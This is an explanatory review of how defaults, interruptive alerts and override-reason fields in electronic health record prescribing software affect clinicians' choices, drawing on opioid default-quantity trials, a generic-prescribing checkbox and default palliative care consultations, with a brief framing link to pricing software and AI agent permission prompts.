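# Defaults and override-reason requirements in clinical decision-support software, and what they predict for pricing software and AI agents

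## What do defaults, alerts and override reasons do in prescribing software?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software clinicians use to keep patient records and order drugs and tests. Most EHRs also include clinical decision support, which are features that advise or steer clinicians as they make decisions. These range from obvious ones, such as a warning that two drugs interact, to ones that are easy to miss, such as a tablet quantity already filled in on the order form. Hospitals and software companies choose when these features appear and how many clicks it takes to get past them.

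Software outside medicine has similar features. A program that recommends rents or shop prices may have an auto-accept setting, which applies a recommended price unless a person rejects it. An AI agent, which carries out tasks such as editing files on a person's behalf, may show a permission prompt, a request for the person to approve its next action. Prescribing is a good place to start because EHRs log each order and click, and some hospitals have randomised the settings.

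### One prescription, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a woman comes to an emergency department with a broken wrist, and her doctor decides to prescribe a few days of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. When the doctor selects the drug, the order form opens already filled in with one tablet every eight hours for five days, a total of 15 tablets. The 15 is a default, the value or choice that takes effect if the user changes nothing. The doctor can change it to 6 or 30, but if she signs the form as it stands, the pharmacy dispenses 15.

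A 2017 North Carolina law limited first opioid prescriptions to five days for acute pain and seven days after surgery, but didn't specify how to monitor or enforce the limits. For *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 hospital administrators and 38 prescribers about how the law was implemented. They describe EHR changes that included pre-filled durations of three, five or seven days and warnings of varying strength. So a default may reflect a legal limit, a guideline or a committee's best guess, and the prescriber often cannot tell which from the form.

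When the doctor presses "sign", the EHR checks the new drug against the patient's record. This patient already takes diazepam, a sedative, and the two drugs together can slow breathing dangerously. The EHR covers the order form with an alert, a message that interrupts an order to warn of a possible problem.

Prescribing software generates alerts by checking each order against a set of rules. In the Boston primary care practices of *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the software compared each new order with the patient's list of active medications, using about 5,000 rules on drug interactions. Commercial databases supplied rules, and a local committee reviewed and approved them. In the two Riyadh hospitals of *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinical pharmacists had rewritten part of the standard rule set to fit local practice.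 In both cases, the software can use only what is in the patient's record. If diazepam is on her list, an order for a drug that interacts with it triggers an alert, even if she gave up diazepam last month or the doctor has just told her to stop taking it for the week.

The doctor clicks "continue" to override the alert, dismissing it and leaving the order unchanged. A box then prompts her for an override reason, an explanation that the user picks from a list or types. The list contains "benefit outweighs risk", "patient has tolerated this combination", "will monitor" and "other". She picks the first, and the prescription for 15 tablets goes to the pharmacy.

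A more demanding version of the box requires an accountable justification. The doctor has to type her reason, and if she leaves the field blank, the software records "no justification given". The main difference is that colleagues can read the entry in the patient's record, and the next doctor to treat the patient may come across it.

### Passive messages, soft stops and hard stops

The alert in this case was fairly easy to dismiss, but designers can make warnings weaker or stronger. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes interruptive alerts, which require a response from the clinician, from passive ones, which only appear on the screen. A line of red text beside the word "oxycodone" would be a passive alert.

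Interruptive alerts are either soft stops or hard stops. The clinician can dismiss a soft stop on the screen. A hard stop blocks the order or releases it only after a substantial step. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of a call to a pharmacist or medical specialist.

Studies define "soft stop" differently, which matters when comparing them. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually needs only an acknowledgement. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a soft stop requires a reason, and an alert that needs only an acknowledgement counts as passive. A trial protocol, *Rationale, design, and implementation protocol of an electronic health record*, avoids the problem by using two scales. An alert is active if it interrupts and passive if it doesn't, and it is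 mandatory if the clinician must either act on it or explain why not, and optional otherwise. It is clearest to call any alert that the clinician can dismiss on the screen a soft stop and to treat the reason field as a separate part, since a hospital can add or remove that field without changing the rest of the alert.

### The least-effort response

The doctor kept the 15 tablets that the software proposed and dismissed the warning that it displayed. She accepted one piece of advice and refused the other, but each choice was the quickest way to carry on.

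Keeping the default of 15 tablets and overriding the alert are both least-effort responses, meaning they let the user's work continue with the fewest steps. The alternatives are slower because of friction, which is the extra time, clicks, typing or explanation that one choice requires compared with another. To prescribe 10 tablets, the doctor must click on the field, delete the 15, type a new number and perhaps correct the number of days. Overriding the alert takes two clicks, but to heed it she must cancel the order, think of another painkiller, check that it suits the patient and fill in a second form.

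| Feature | What the clinician must do to continue | Least-effort response |
|---|---|---|
| Default quantity | Nothing | Accept the preset number |
| Passive message | Nothing | Carry on, having read it or not |
| Soft stop | Dismiss the message | Override |
| Soft stop with a reason field | Dismiss the message and give a reason | Override with the first reason that the software accepts |
| Hard stop | Change the order, or complete a step such as a phone call | Whichever is quicker: another drug, the call, or a way round the block |

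The least-effort account explains both why defaults shift prescribed quantities and why clinicians override most alerts. A general tendency to trust software would explain only the effect of defaults, and a general tendency to distrust it would explain only the overrides. The least-effort account also predicts that if a hospital moves the extra effort from one choice to another, clinicians should shift towards the choice that has become easier, even if the medical content on the screen stays the same.

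Another explanation is that clinicians are simply using their judgement. Fifteen tablets may have been the right amount for a broken wrist, or the doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together before without trouble. For a single prescription, nobody can tell from the clicks which explanation is true, and often both will be. A hospital can help separate them by changing the friction and little else. If it lowers the default from 15 tablets to 10 overnight, patients need as much pain relief as they did the day before, so a fall in quantities would show that need alone was not setting them. This test is imperfect, because some doctors may take the new number as the hospital's advice and follow it for that reason. Adding a compulsory reason field to an existing alert is a somewhat cleaner test, because the field contains no new medical information, though doctors may read it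 as a sign that the hospital takes the warning seriously.

Alert fatigue, which people often confuse with the least-effort response, is a decline in attention to alerts after exposure to many of them, especially irrelevant ones. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* describes users starting to ignore critical alerts along with trivial ones. A clinician can take the least-effort response at the first alert, before any fatigue has built up. Showing fewer alerts should therefore help with fatigue, but it doesn't change how much effort it takes to heed a remaining alert compared with overriding it.

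### How interaction checks became standard

American EHRs include drug-interaction alerts largely because of a subsidy. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors payments for adopting a certified EHR and making "meaningful use" of it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, set the conditions in stages. One first-stage condition, described in CMS's *Drug Interaction Checks* (2010), was a yes-or-no measure of whether the clinician had kept drug-drug and drug-allergy checks switched on for the whole reporting period, with no exemptions.

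The second stage kept the checks and asked for five further decision-support features. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that between 2013 and 2014, as the second stage came in, the share of non-federal acute care hospitals with a certified EHR rose from 59 to 97 per cent, and the share of office-based physicians with one rose from 48 to 74 per cent.

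To be certified for the check, a product must warn of contraindications before the clinician completes the order and let an administrator or a named set of users adjust the severity levels, according to ONC's *§170.315(a)(4) Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE*. (ONC is the federal office that certifies health software, and CPOE stands for computerised provider order entry.) ONC leaves the form of the warning to the developer. It expects checks only on structured data, so an allergy typed into a free-text note need not trigger a warning. The interaction-check criterion doesn't mention override reasons in the regulation text that FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, so the box that asked the doctor for a reason was a choice by the vendor or the hospital.

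CMS asked whether the check was on, so a hospital with five well-aimed warnings a day and one with five hundred that everyone dismisses could both answer yes. The market changed at the same time. According to AHRQ, researchers in the 1990s and 2000s built decision support for their own hospitals and tuned it to their patients, whereas current tools are mostly vendor products with less local tailoring. Both developments probably increased the number of irrelevant alerts, although neither the incentive rules nor the certification text required hospitals to show so many.

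By 2020, decision support was no longer among the four objectives hospitals reported on, according to CMS's *2020 Program Requirements Medicare*. The certification criterion has lasted longer. In October 2026 ONC issued a deregulatory rule that cuts 14 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* does not list interaction checks among the proposed changes, and they are not among the clinical criteria at the start of the final text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

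### What the records measure well, and what they miss

An EHR can store the quantity on each order, each alert that appeared and how the clinician responded. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, for example, uses three and a half years of such data from a network of New York clinics, including diagnoses, alerts and responses, so it did not have to rely on clinicians' memories. Researchers use these logs to calculate the override rate, the share of displayed alerts that clinicians override.

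The override rate does not distinguish careless overrides from sound ones. To do that, reviewers check the drug list, laboratory results and notes in the patient's record and decide whether the clinician should have heeded the alert. If so, they classify the override as inappropriate. Few other fields record the circumstances of each decision so fully, but reviewers can disagree, and they see only what somebody wrote down.

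Hospitals can also vary the software itself. *Rationale, design, and implementation protocol of an electronic health record* describes a trial in which a new tool switched on only for clinicians randomly assigned to it, while their colleagues worked as before. The Veterans Affairs record software comes with a set of order checks turned off, and WorldVistA's *Local Order Checking* explains that each site can turn them on for individuals or teams. Other designs randomise whole clinics, or the month in which a clinic gets the change. Compared with randomising by clinic, randomising by clinician gives more units to compare but makes it more likely that people in the comparison group pick up the new habit from a colleague.

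The evidence is weakest on patient outcomes. Of the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, only ten or eleven reported any (the review's abstract and text give different counts). AHRQ notes that researchers have generally measured the benefits and harms of decision support in separate studies and settings, which makes the net benefit hard to estimate.

Part of the reason is that serious harms are rare, so a trial needs many patients to detect a change in them. With the conventional 5 per cent risk of a false positive and 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs about 200 alerts in each group to show that a new design cuts the override rate from 90 to 80 per cent. To show that the same design halves a serious harm from 1 patient in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it needs about 47,000 patients in each group. Real trials need more in both cases, because one clinician's decisions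 resemble each other. The harm may also happen weeks later, at home or in another hospital, where the first hospital's EHR doesn't record it. Most of the evidence is therefore about what clinicians ordered, which shows only indirectly whether patients were better off.

Many studies have no randomisation at all. Bell and colleagues found 13 randomised trials among their 69 studies. The other 56 compared periods before and after a change or followed a series over time, and only 12 of those accounted for seasonal influences. A plain before-and-after comparison goes wrong if prescribing was already changing for other reasons, as opioid prescribing in the United States was. The common remedy is difference-in-differences: the change in the treated group minus the change over the same period in the comparison group. With invented figures for the average number of tablets per prescription:

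- Hospital with a new default: 20 before, 14 after, a change of −6.
- Comparison hospital: 18 before, 16 after, a change of −2.

The estimate is −6 − (−2) = −4, or four fewer tablets per prescription. The before-and-after figure of six overstates the effect because it includes a two-tablet decline that was happening anyway. The hospitals can start at different levels, but the method assumes that the first hospital would also have fallen by two tablets without the new default. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the two hospitals moved in parallel in earlier months. Even if they did, the estimate would include any effect of an opioid training course that the first hospital began in the same week as it changed the default.

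## How far does a default quantity move what is prescribed?

When a hospital lowers the default quantity on its opioid order form, clinicians usually prescribe fewer tablets, but the average prescription falls by much less than the default does. In two randomised trials covering more than 25,000 prescriptions, lowering the default by ten tablets or more reduced the average prescription by roughly one or two tablets. Studies that only compare prescribing before and after the change tend to report bigger effects, partly because American doctors were already prescribing fewer opioids.

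### Unannounced defaults in two emergency departments

Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) ran their trial in two emergency departments between November 2016 and July 2017. George's *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change* (2020) gives the earlier defaults as 20 tablets at UCSF Medical Center and 12 at Highland Hospital in Oakland. Every four weeks over a 20-week period, the researchers changed the default to a randomly chosen setting of 5, 10, 15 or blank. When it was blank, clinicians had to type a number. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reports that clinicians could still prescribe any quantity and that nobody told them about the changes or the study.

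The analysis covered 4,320 prescriptions by 104 clinicians. For each extra tablet in the default, clinicians prescribed 0.19 more tablets. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.15 to 0.22. In a multivariable model, which adjusts for other differences between prescriptions, the increase was 0.08 tablets, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.12.

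That is a large drop for a randomised study, because patients' ages and sexes should have been similar under each random setting, so adjusting for them shouldn't change much. The drop more likely comes from the two old defaults, which were 20 at UCSF and 12 at Highland. If UCSF doctors wrote larger prescriptions anyway, part of the simple slope reflects that habit rather than the default. To the extent that the model removed this difference between hospitals, 0.08 is the more reliable figure.

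The researchers also compared the default settings in pairs. Clinicians prescribed fewer tablets under the lower default in eight comparisons, and six showed no difference, according to Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020). In the remaining comparison, clinicians prescribed more tablets under a default of 10 than under a default of 12. This result may also reflect differences between the hospitals, since only Highland had started at 12.

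The trial provides little evidence on whether patients did worse. *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings* (Fernandez, 2020) reports that the researchers considered the risk of harm "very low", and clinicians could always prescribe more than the default. But George notes that the researchers did not track undertreated pain or return visits.

### What a cut from 20 to 10 would do

Suppose a hospital cuts its default from 20 tablets to 10, and its clinicians prescribe 14.8 tablets on average, as they did in the two departments before the trial. The two slopes give:

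- Simple slope: 10 × 0.19 = 1.9 fewer tablets. The average falls from 14.8 to 12.9, or by 13 per cent.
- Multivariable slope: 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 fewer tablets. The average falls from 14.8 to 14.0, or by 5 per cent.

The confidence intervals run from 1.5 to 2.2 tablets for the simple slope and from 0.4 to 1.2 tablets for the other estimate. If every clinician had accepted the default, the quantity prescribed would have fallen by ten tablets.

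If clinicians accept the default on a fixed share of prescriptions and ignore it on the rest, the slope equals that share. On that reading, between one in twelve and one in five prescriptions would follow the default wherever the hospital set it.

The pairwise results, however, are uneven. HCPLive reports that clinicians prescribed 1.8 fewer tablets with a default of 5 than with a default of 10, 1.8 fewer than with 15, and 2.9 fewer than with 20. So lowering the default from 15 to 10 seems to have had almost no effect, while lowering it from 10 to 5 had a much larger one. Subtracting 1.8 from 2.9 gives about 1.1 fewer tablets for a cut from 20 to 10, which falls between the estimates from the two slopes. But the slopes are averages over the settings tested, so a hospital planning to cut a default from 60 to 30 should not just multiply a slope by 30.

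### A 10-tablet default at 18 of 36 sites

In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) randomised sites instead of weeks. They matched the 32 primary care practices and four emergency departments of Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx on features such as specialty and number of visits. Half the sites got a default of 10 tablets for the common short-acting opioids. The rest kept their existing forms, where the quantity was typically preset to 30 or left blank. They followed 21,331 patients with new prescriptions, from six months before the change to 18 months after it.

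| Outcome | 10-tablet sites, before and after | Comparison sites, before and after | Adjusted difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | 38.3% → 54.1% | 28.4% → 36.0% | +7.6 percentage points |
| Mean tablets | 32.2 → 25.3 | 45.1 → 34.7 | −2.1 tablets |
| Median tablets | 15 → 10 | 15 → 12 | not estimated |

The first row is solid. Plain subtraction gives 15.8 − 7.6 = 8.2 percentage points, close to the adjusted 7.6.

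The default clearly led to more small prescriptions, but its effect on the total number of tablets is less certain. The mean quantity fell by 6.9 tablets at the 10-tablet sites and by 10.4 at the comparison sites, so plain subtraction suggests that the new default *raised* quantities by 3.5 tablets. The comparison sites started with a much higher mean, and a few very large prescriptions can change a mean substantially. The researchers therefore used a model of proportional changes that adjusts for the mix of patients, prescribers and sites. Even in proportional terms, the raw fall was slightly larger at the comparison sites (23 per cent against 21), so the estimate of 2.1 fewer tablets depends on the adjustments.

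The effect on small prescriptions lasted. Between six and 18 months after the change, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by a further 2 percentage points relative to the comparison sites.

A smaller first prescription achieves little if the patient soon needs another. Bachhuber and colleagues found no significant difference in reorders over the following 30 days, and patients at the 10-tablet sites received 2.7 fewer tablets in total over that period. Measured in morphine milligram equivalents, a common unit of opioid strength, the 30-day total was 15.8 units lower. The confidence interval ran from 33.8 lower to 2.2 higher, so the total may not have fallen at all.

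The results were worse for schedule II opioids, the legal class that includes stronger drugs such as oxycodone. Compared with its effect on weaker opioids, the new default increased reorders by 4.8 percentage points and emergency visits by 1.7. It also increased the total prescribed over 30 days by about five 5 mg oxycodone tablets. The analysis was exploratory, and the records covered only care within Montefiore, but the results are consistent with ten tablets being too few for some of the patients in the most pain.

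A smaller trial in the same borough also suggests that a default can be too low. In *Reducing Opioid Analgesic Prescribing in Dentistry Through Prescribing Defaults* (2023), one dental site got a 10-tablet default, one got a 5-tablet default and one had no change. At the 10-tablet site, dentists prescribed 3.3 fewer tablets than expected from the comparison site's trend. At the 5-tablet site, the quantity did not change significantly, but reorders rose by 2.6 percentage points. Each group had only one site, so a new dentist or a different mix of extractions could have produced either result.

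### Prescriptions gather at the default, from both sides

The average quantity prescribed can stay the same while many individual prescriptions change. *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities* (Delgado, Shofer and colleagues, 2018) examines two University of Pennsylvania emergency departments that replaced their record software in 2015. In the old software, clinicians had to type the number of tablets. The new software listed an order for 10 tablets first and one for 20 second. Clinicians could edit either order or search a database in which the default was 28.

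Across 3,264 prescriptions for a common oxycodone and acetaminophen tablet, the share written for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6 to 43.3 per cent. One department switched to the new software four weeks before the other, and during those weeks its share rose by 27.8 percentage points relative to the other department's. A trend common to both departments therefore cannot explain much of the increase.

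| Tablets prescribed | Change in share of prescriptions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | −5.0 |
| Exactly 10 | +22.8 |
| 11 to 19 | −13.3 |
| Exactly 20 | −6.7 |
| More than 20 | +2.3 |

Of the 25 percentage points that shifted to the default of 10 tablets, 20 came from larger prescriptions and 5 from smaller ones. Some patients who would have received six or eight tablets appear to have received ten because of a setting that hospitals often use to reduce prescribing.

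A small cluster of prescriptions also formed at the database's default of 28 tablets. After the change, half of the prescriptions for more than 20 tablets were for exactly 28, up from 4 per cent. There is no obvious medical reason for this shift.

Some prescriptions rose and others fell, so the mean did not change significantly. The medians fell only slightly, from 11.3 to 10 in one department and from 12.6 to 10.9 in the other. These clinicians had already been prescribing close to 10 tablets, so the new default had little room to lower the total. Delgado and colleagues conclude that hospitals should start from the lowest quantity their clinicians already prescribe. That would prevent most of the increases, although the 5-tablet dental site is a reason not to go too low.

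### A default set from what patients took

Most of the defaults in these studies were round numbers or estimates of a few days' supply. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, instead began by asking patients aged 12 to 25 how many opioid doses they took after having their tonsils out at the University of Michigan. The median was 6.5 doses, while the default on the children's surgical service's order form was 30. The researchers lowered the default to 12, reasoning that this would cover most patients, although a quarter of those surveyed had taken 14.2 doses or more.

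The head of the service emailed the surgeons to say that the order form was changing, but not how. The comparison group was the hospital's general ear, nose and throat service, which kept its old settings and treated mostly young adults. The study included 237 patients and was not randomised.

On the children's service, prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose from 1 of 70 before the change to 27 of 61 after it. On the general service they fell from 2 of 46 to none of 60. The adjusted difference was 45.5 percentage points. The average prescription on the children's service fell from 22.3 doses to 16.1, and the adjusted estimate is a 29 per cent reduction. That is about 6.5 doses for an 18-dose cut in the default, or 0.36 of a dose for each dose removed from the default, nearly twice the larger of Montoy's slopes.

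Satisfaction with pain control did not change significantly. The refill result is less reassuring, with an adjusted increase of 22.6 percentage points and an interval from −0.4 to 45.5, which only just includes zero. Much of that estimate comes from a fall in refills on the general service, but a real problem could easily go undetected in a study this small. Sleep also got worse relative to the comparison group, by 3.5 points on a scale from 4 to 20, but the analysis included 18 patient-reported outcomes, so this result could be due to chance.

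### Announced changes and falling prescriptions

Hospitals usually announce changes to prescribing forms, so the effect of an announced change is more relevant to most of them. In *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*, Johnson, Lu and colleagues (2024) lowered the default for six opioids from 20 tablets to 12 at a large academic emergency department in March 2021, after telling staff in two emails and at two meetings. The average prescription fell from 14.01 tablets to 12.00. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who had been prescribing more than physicians, reduced their averages by 2.3 and 2.8 tablets, and physicians reduced theirs by 1.2.

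Clinicians in this study evidently did not deliberately override the new default on a large scale, as some researchers had worried they would if they knew about it. But the study cannot show how much of the fall came from the default, the emails or other causes, and Johnson and colleagues state that their design does not support a causal reading.

They also argue, mistakenly, that a default of 12 tablets could lower an average of 14 by two at most. If half of a department's prescriptions are for 8 tablets and half are for 20, the average is 14, and moving only the 20s to 12 lowers it to 10. The possible drop depends on how many prescriptions are above the new default and by how much.

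The larger difficulty is the missing comparison group. The Bronx trial illustrates how much a background decline can add to a before-and-after estimate. If Bachhuber and colleagues had looked only at the 10-tablet sites, they would have reported a 15.8-point rise in small prescriptions and a fall of 6.9 tablets, which are about twice and more than three times their adjusted estimates, respectively. Prescriptions also shrank at the comparison sites, which had no new default.

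The longer a study runs, the more of the general decline in opioid prescribing it includes. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* (Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues, 2024) followed seven hospitals that cut their default from 30 tablets to 12 in May 2017. The average prescription after surgery fell from the equivalent of 32 oxycodone tablets in 2017 to 21 in 2021, and the researchers credit the default with benefits that kept growing. However, their data begin in the month of the change, so nearly all of this fall in prescription size happened after the default was cut. Over the same years, the number of opioid prescriptions in Connecticut fell by 20 per cent.

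The distribution of quantities is another reason for doubt. The share of prescriptions equal to the default rose from 14.2 to 23.8 per cent, but the share below it rose more, from 17.8 to 34.6 per cent. At the Pennsylvania departments, the share below the default fell. A default of 12 doesn't make it easier to prescribe 8, so most of the increase in prescriptions below 12 probably had other causes, such as surgeons' growing awareness of the risks of opioids.

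*Reduction in Hospital System Opioid Prescribing for Acute Pain* (Slovis, Riggio and colleagues, 2021) examined 78,246 prescriptions from the year before and the year after a Philadelphia hospital system changed its order form. The median fell from 54 tablets to 42. The new form set a 10-tablet default, but it also made the duration field compulsory and replaced the shortcut buttons with a single one for three days. Because all three changes happened together and the study had no comparison group, we cannot tell how much the default contributed. The median was still more than four times the default, so many clinicians were not accepting it.

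The quantity prescribed can also fall after a default is removed. In another before-and-after study, *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) report 15 per cent fewer tablets per prescription after an emergency department removed its 20-tablet default.

Dividing the fall in the average prescription by the cut in the default gives a rough way to compare the studies. The table includes the first study of the Connecticut change, by Chiu and colleagues (2018), which Slovis and colleagues summarise.

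| Study | Change in default | Comparison | Fall in average prescription | Fall per tablet or dose cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montoy and colleagues | Several settings | Randomised four-week blocks | Depends on setting | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Bachhuber and colleagues | Typically 30 or blank, to 10 | Randomised sites | 2.1 | About 0.1, counting from 30 |
| Chua and colleagues | 30 to 12 | Another surgical service | About 6.5 | 0.36 |
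| Johnson and colleagues | 20 to 12 | None | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Chiu and colleagues | 30 to 12 | None | 5.2 | 0.29 |

Both randomised trials found smaller effects than both uncontrolled studies, as a background decline in prescribing would produce. The settings also differ, and five studies are too few to separate the two explanations. The Michigan study had a comparison group and still found a large effect, at least for one routine operation with its own order form. Johnson and colleagues note, however, that opioid prescribing rose nationally during the COVID-19 pandemic, which overlapped with their study, so a simple comparison might understate the effect of their change.

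### Effort, implied advice and anchoring

A default could change a prescription in at least three ways. The least-effort explanation is that doctors edit the default only when it is far enough from the quantity they want. If the default is 10 tablets, a doctor who wants 12 would accept it because the difference is too small to bother editing the field, while a doctor who wants 30 would change it to 30. Prescriptions should therefore cluster at the default, and most of those that shift should come from quantities slightly above or below it.

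When a default works as implied advice, the doctor treats the number as the hospital's view of the right amount. The default should then have the most influence on doctors who are unsure how much to prescribe, and it should have no influence when the number looks absurd.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even if the number carries no information. A doctor who sees a default of 10 might change it to 15, when on a blank form she would have typed 20. If so, the default also affects prescriptions that don't match it.

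Montoy's team did not announce the change, so emails and training cannot have caused the effect. Any of these three mechanisms still could have, because all of them work through the number on the screen.

The shape of the distribution is more informative. Anchoring alone would spread prescriptions around the default, so the spikes at exactly 10 and 28 tablets in Pennsylvania suggest that doctors were saving effort or treating the default as advice. However, the new software also listed 20 tablets as an option, just below 10, and choosing it took less work than typing a number had in the old software. If only effort mattered, prescriptions for 20 should have become more common, but their share fell by 6.7 percentage points. Doctors may have taken the first item on the list as the recommended one, or the departments may have been cutting back on larger prescriptions anyway.

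In Michigan, the effect appeared only in prescriptions written with the order form. After the change, surgeons wrote prescriptions for nine patients on the children's service without using the form, and none of the nine got 12 doses. Junior doctors rotated between the two services, yet no patient on the general service got 12 doses either. The numbers are small, but they suggest that doctors did not come to believe 12 was the right amount and apply that belief elsewhere. They could still have been treating 12 as a recommendation each time they used the form.

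A year after the change, Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 of the surgeons and trainees involved for *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*. None had noticed the new default, although ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses. One trainee seemed to treat defaults as something close to implied advice: "We're very hardwired to believe Epic," meaning the hospital's record software. Another, talking about the rush between operations, suggested that changing them took too much effort: "We're not gonna override things."

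Both mechanisms are probably at work, but interviews are a poor way to judge how much each contributes. Several of the doctors who had written 12-dose prescriptions were sure that the new default had not affected them, and people who can't tell whether a setting changed their behaviour are unlikely to know why it did.

Experience may also affect how closely prescribers follow a default. One senior surgeon thought that defaults could signal the right amount to trainees, "although not for me". A 2018 study offers some support for the point about trainees. Surgical trainees were the least likely to depart from a new default, according to researchers quoted in EHRIntelligence's *Transparency Key for Default Opioid Dosing EHR Interventions*. This fits the idea that prescribers treat a default as implied advice, since trainees know less about how much patients need. But trainees may also be busier,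 so the finding would fit equally well with the idea that prescribers keep a default to save effort.

There is less evidence on anchoring. If clinicians' estimates shift towards the number on the screen, a default of 5 should lower quantities at least as much as a default of 10. The default of 5 lowered them more than the default of 10 in Montoy's emergency departments, but had no significant effect at the dental sites. Comparing only the prescriptions that clinicians edited would not show whether anchoring occurs, because the default also affects who edits.

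A better test would print a suggested quantity beside a blank field, so that every doctor has to type a number. Any effect would then have to come from advice or anchoring, because following the suggestion would save almost no work. Knowing the mechanism matters most when a default is badly wrong. One Michigan trainee recalled forms with a default of a single dose, and others with a default far larger than the team would ever give. If doctors accept defaults mainly to save effort, most will correct errors that large, but if they accept them mainly as implied advice, the least experienced doctors are the most likely to leave the errors uncorrected.

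## Why do some defaults move almost everyone and others few?

A hospital can preset a number, such as 10 tablets, or a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to order a blood test with a transfusion. Yes-or-no defaults, which resemble the auto-accept setting in pricing software, often determine most of the decisions they apply to. The opioid defaults in the randomised trials lowered the average prescription by only a tablet or two. Some of that contrast comes from the units, because a share of decisions is hard to compare with an average number of tablets. The best-supported explanation for the rest is that defaults have more effect when clinicians care less about the choice.

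### A checkbox for brand-name drugs

Pharmacies sell many drugs both under a brand name and as a cheaper generic equivalent. In November 2014 the University of Pennsylvania Health System added a checkbox labelled "dispense as written" to its prescription screen. If the doctor left the box empty, the prescription was for the generic.

Healio's *Changing default options in EHR increases generic prescribing rates* (2016) reports an analysis by Mitesh Patel and colleagues of prescriptions for ten common conditions between January 2014 and June 2015. The generic share rose from 75.3 to 98.4 per cent. The change in what patients took was probably smaller, because pharmacies often replace brand-name drugs with generics.

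The same health system had already tried a weaker default. In January 2012 its internal medicine clinics changed their drug search to show only generics at first, so doctors who wanted a brand had to click another tab. *Using default options within the electronic health record* (2014) compared two of these clinics with two family medicine clinics that kept the old display. Generic prescribing rose 5.4 percentage points more than at the comparison clinics, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 8.7.

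Getting a brand-name drug took about one extra click under either design, so effort probably doesn't explain why one default had four times the effect of the other. The difference more likely came from doctors who already had a brand in mind. With the new search display, they would notice that the brand was missing and could look for it. With the checkbox, they could choose the brand and sign as usual, and the patient would still get a prescription for the generic. But the two studies covered different drugs and clinics, and the 23-point rise comes from a simple before-and-after comparison.

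Doctors opted out and insisted on the brand 22 per cent of the time for Synthroid, a brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, compared with about 2 per cent of the time for most other drugs. Penn Medicine notes that Synthroid's hormone levels differ from the generic's. Generic prescribing of levothyroxine rose 15.6 percentage points less than it did for drugs with similar starting rates.

### Consultations that doctors had to cancel

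Palliative care aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness, and patients can have it alongside treatment meant to cure them. Hospital patients usually see a palliative care specialist only if their doctor requests a consultation. *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* (Raeke, 2024) describes a trial in which Kate Courtright and colleagues made these consultations the default. The trial covered 11 hospitals and more than 34,000 patients, who were 65 or older and had chronic lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Each hospital began with usual care and switched to default orders on a randomly assigned date.

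On a patient's second afternoon in hospital, the EHR created a consultation order and alerted the doctor, explaining why the patient qualified and how to cancel. The order became active 24 hours later. Scott Halpern, the trial's senior author, said on the GeriPal podcast that cancelling a consultation was no harder than normally requesting one. The trial therefore moved the same small effort from requesting a consultation to cancelling one, and did so openly.

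Doctors cancelled fewer than 10 per cent of the default orders for palliative care consultations. The share of patients who saw a specialist rose from 16.6 to 43.9 per cent, and consultations happened 1.2 days sooner. But about 45 per cent of patients had an order that nobody cancelled and still never saw a specialist. The default created the order, but a consultation also required a specialist with time to visit. The researchers left staffing to the hospitals, and busy palliative care teams chose whom to see. Other patients went home or died before a specialist saw them.

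Patient outcomes changed much less than orders did. Median length of stay, the main outcome, differed by only 0.5 per cent, with an interval from 3.5 per cent shorter to 2.5 per cent longer. More patients left hospital for hospice care and more had do-not-resuscitate orders, while the hospital death rate did not change significantly. The consultations thus seem to have affected decisions about care near the end of life. The trial didn't measure whether patients felt better or got the care they wanted.

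A secondary analysis looks more favourable. Among patients who saw a specialist only because of the default, the estimated median stay was 9.6 per cent shorter. Nobody can pick these patients out individually, so the researchers inferred the effect from the random timing of the switch. The simplest version of this method divides the overall effect by the share of patients whose care changed:

- Share who saw a specialist because of the default: 43.9 − 16.6 = 27.3 per cent.
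- Implied reduction in their stay: 0.5 ÷ 0.273, or about 2 per cent.

Division works less well with medians than with averages, but the gap between 2 and 9.6 suggests that the published figure depends heavily on the statistical model. The method also assumes that the default affected the stay only through the consultation. But an alert about a seriously ill patient might have prompted the doctor to discuss going home, whether or not a specialist came.

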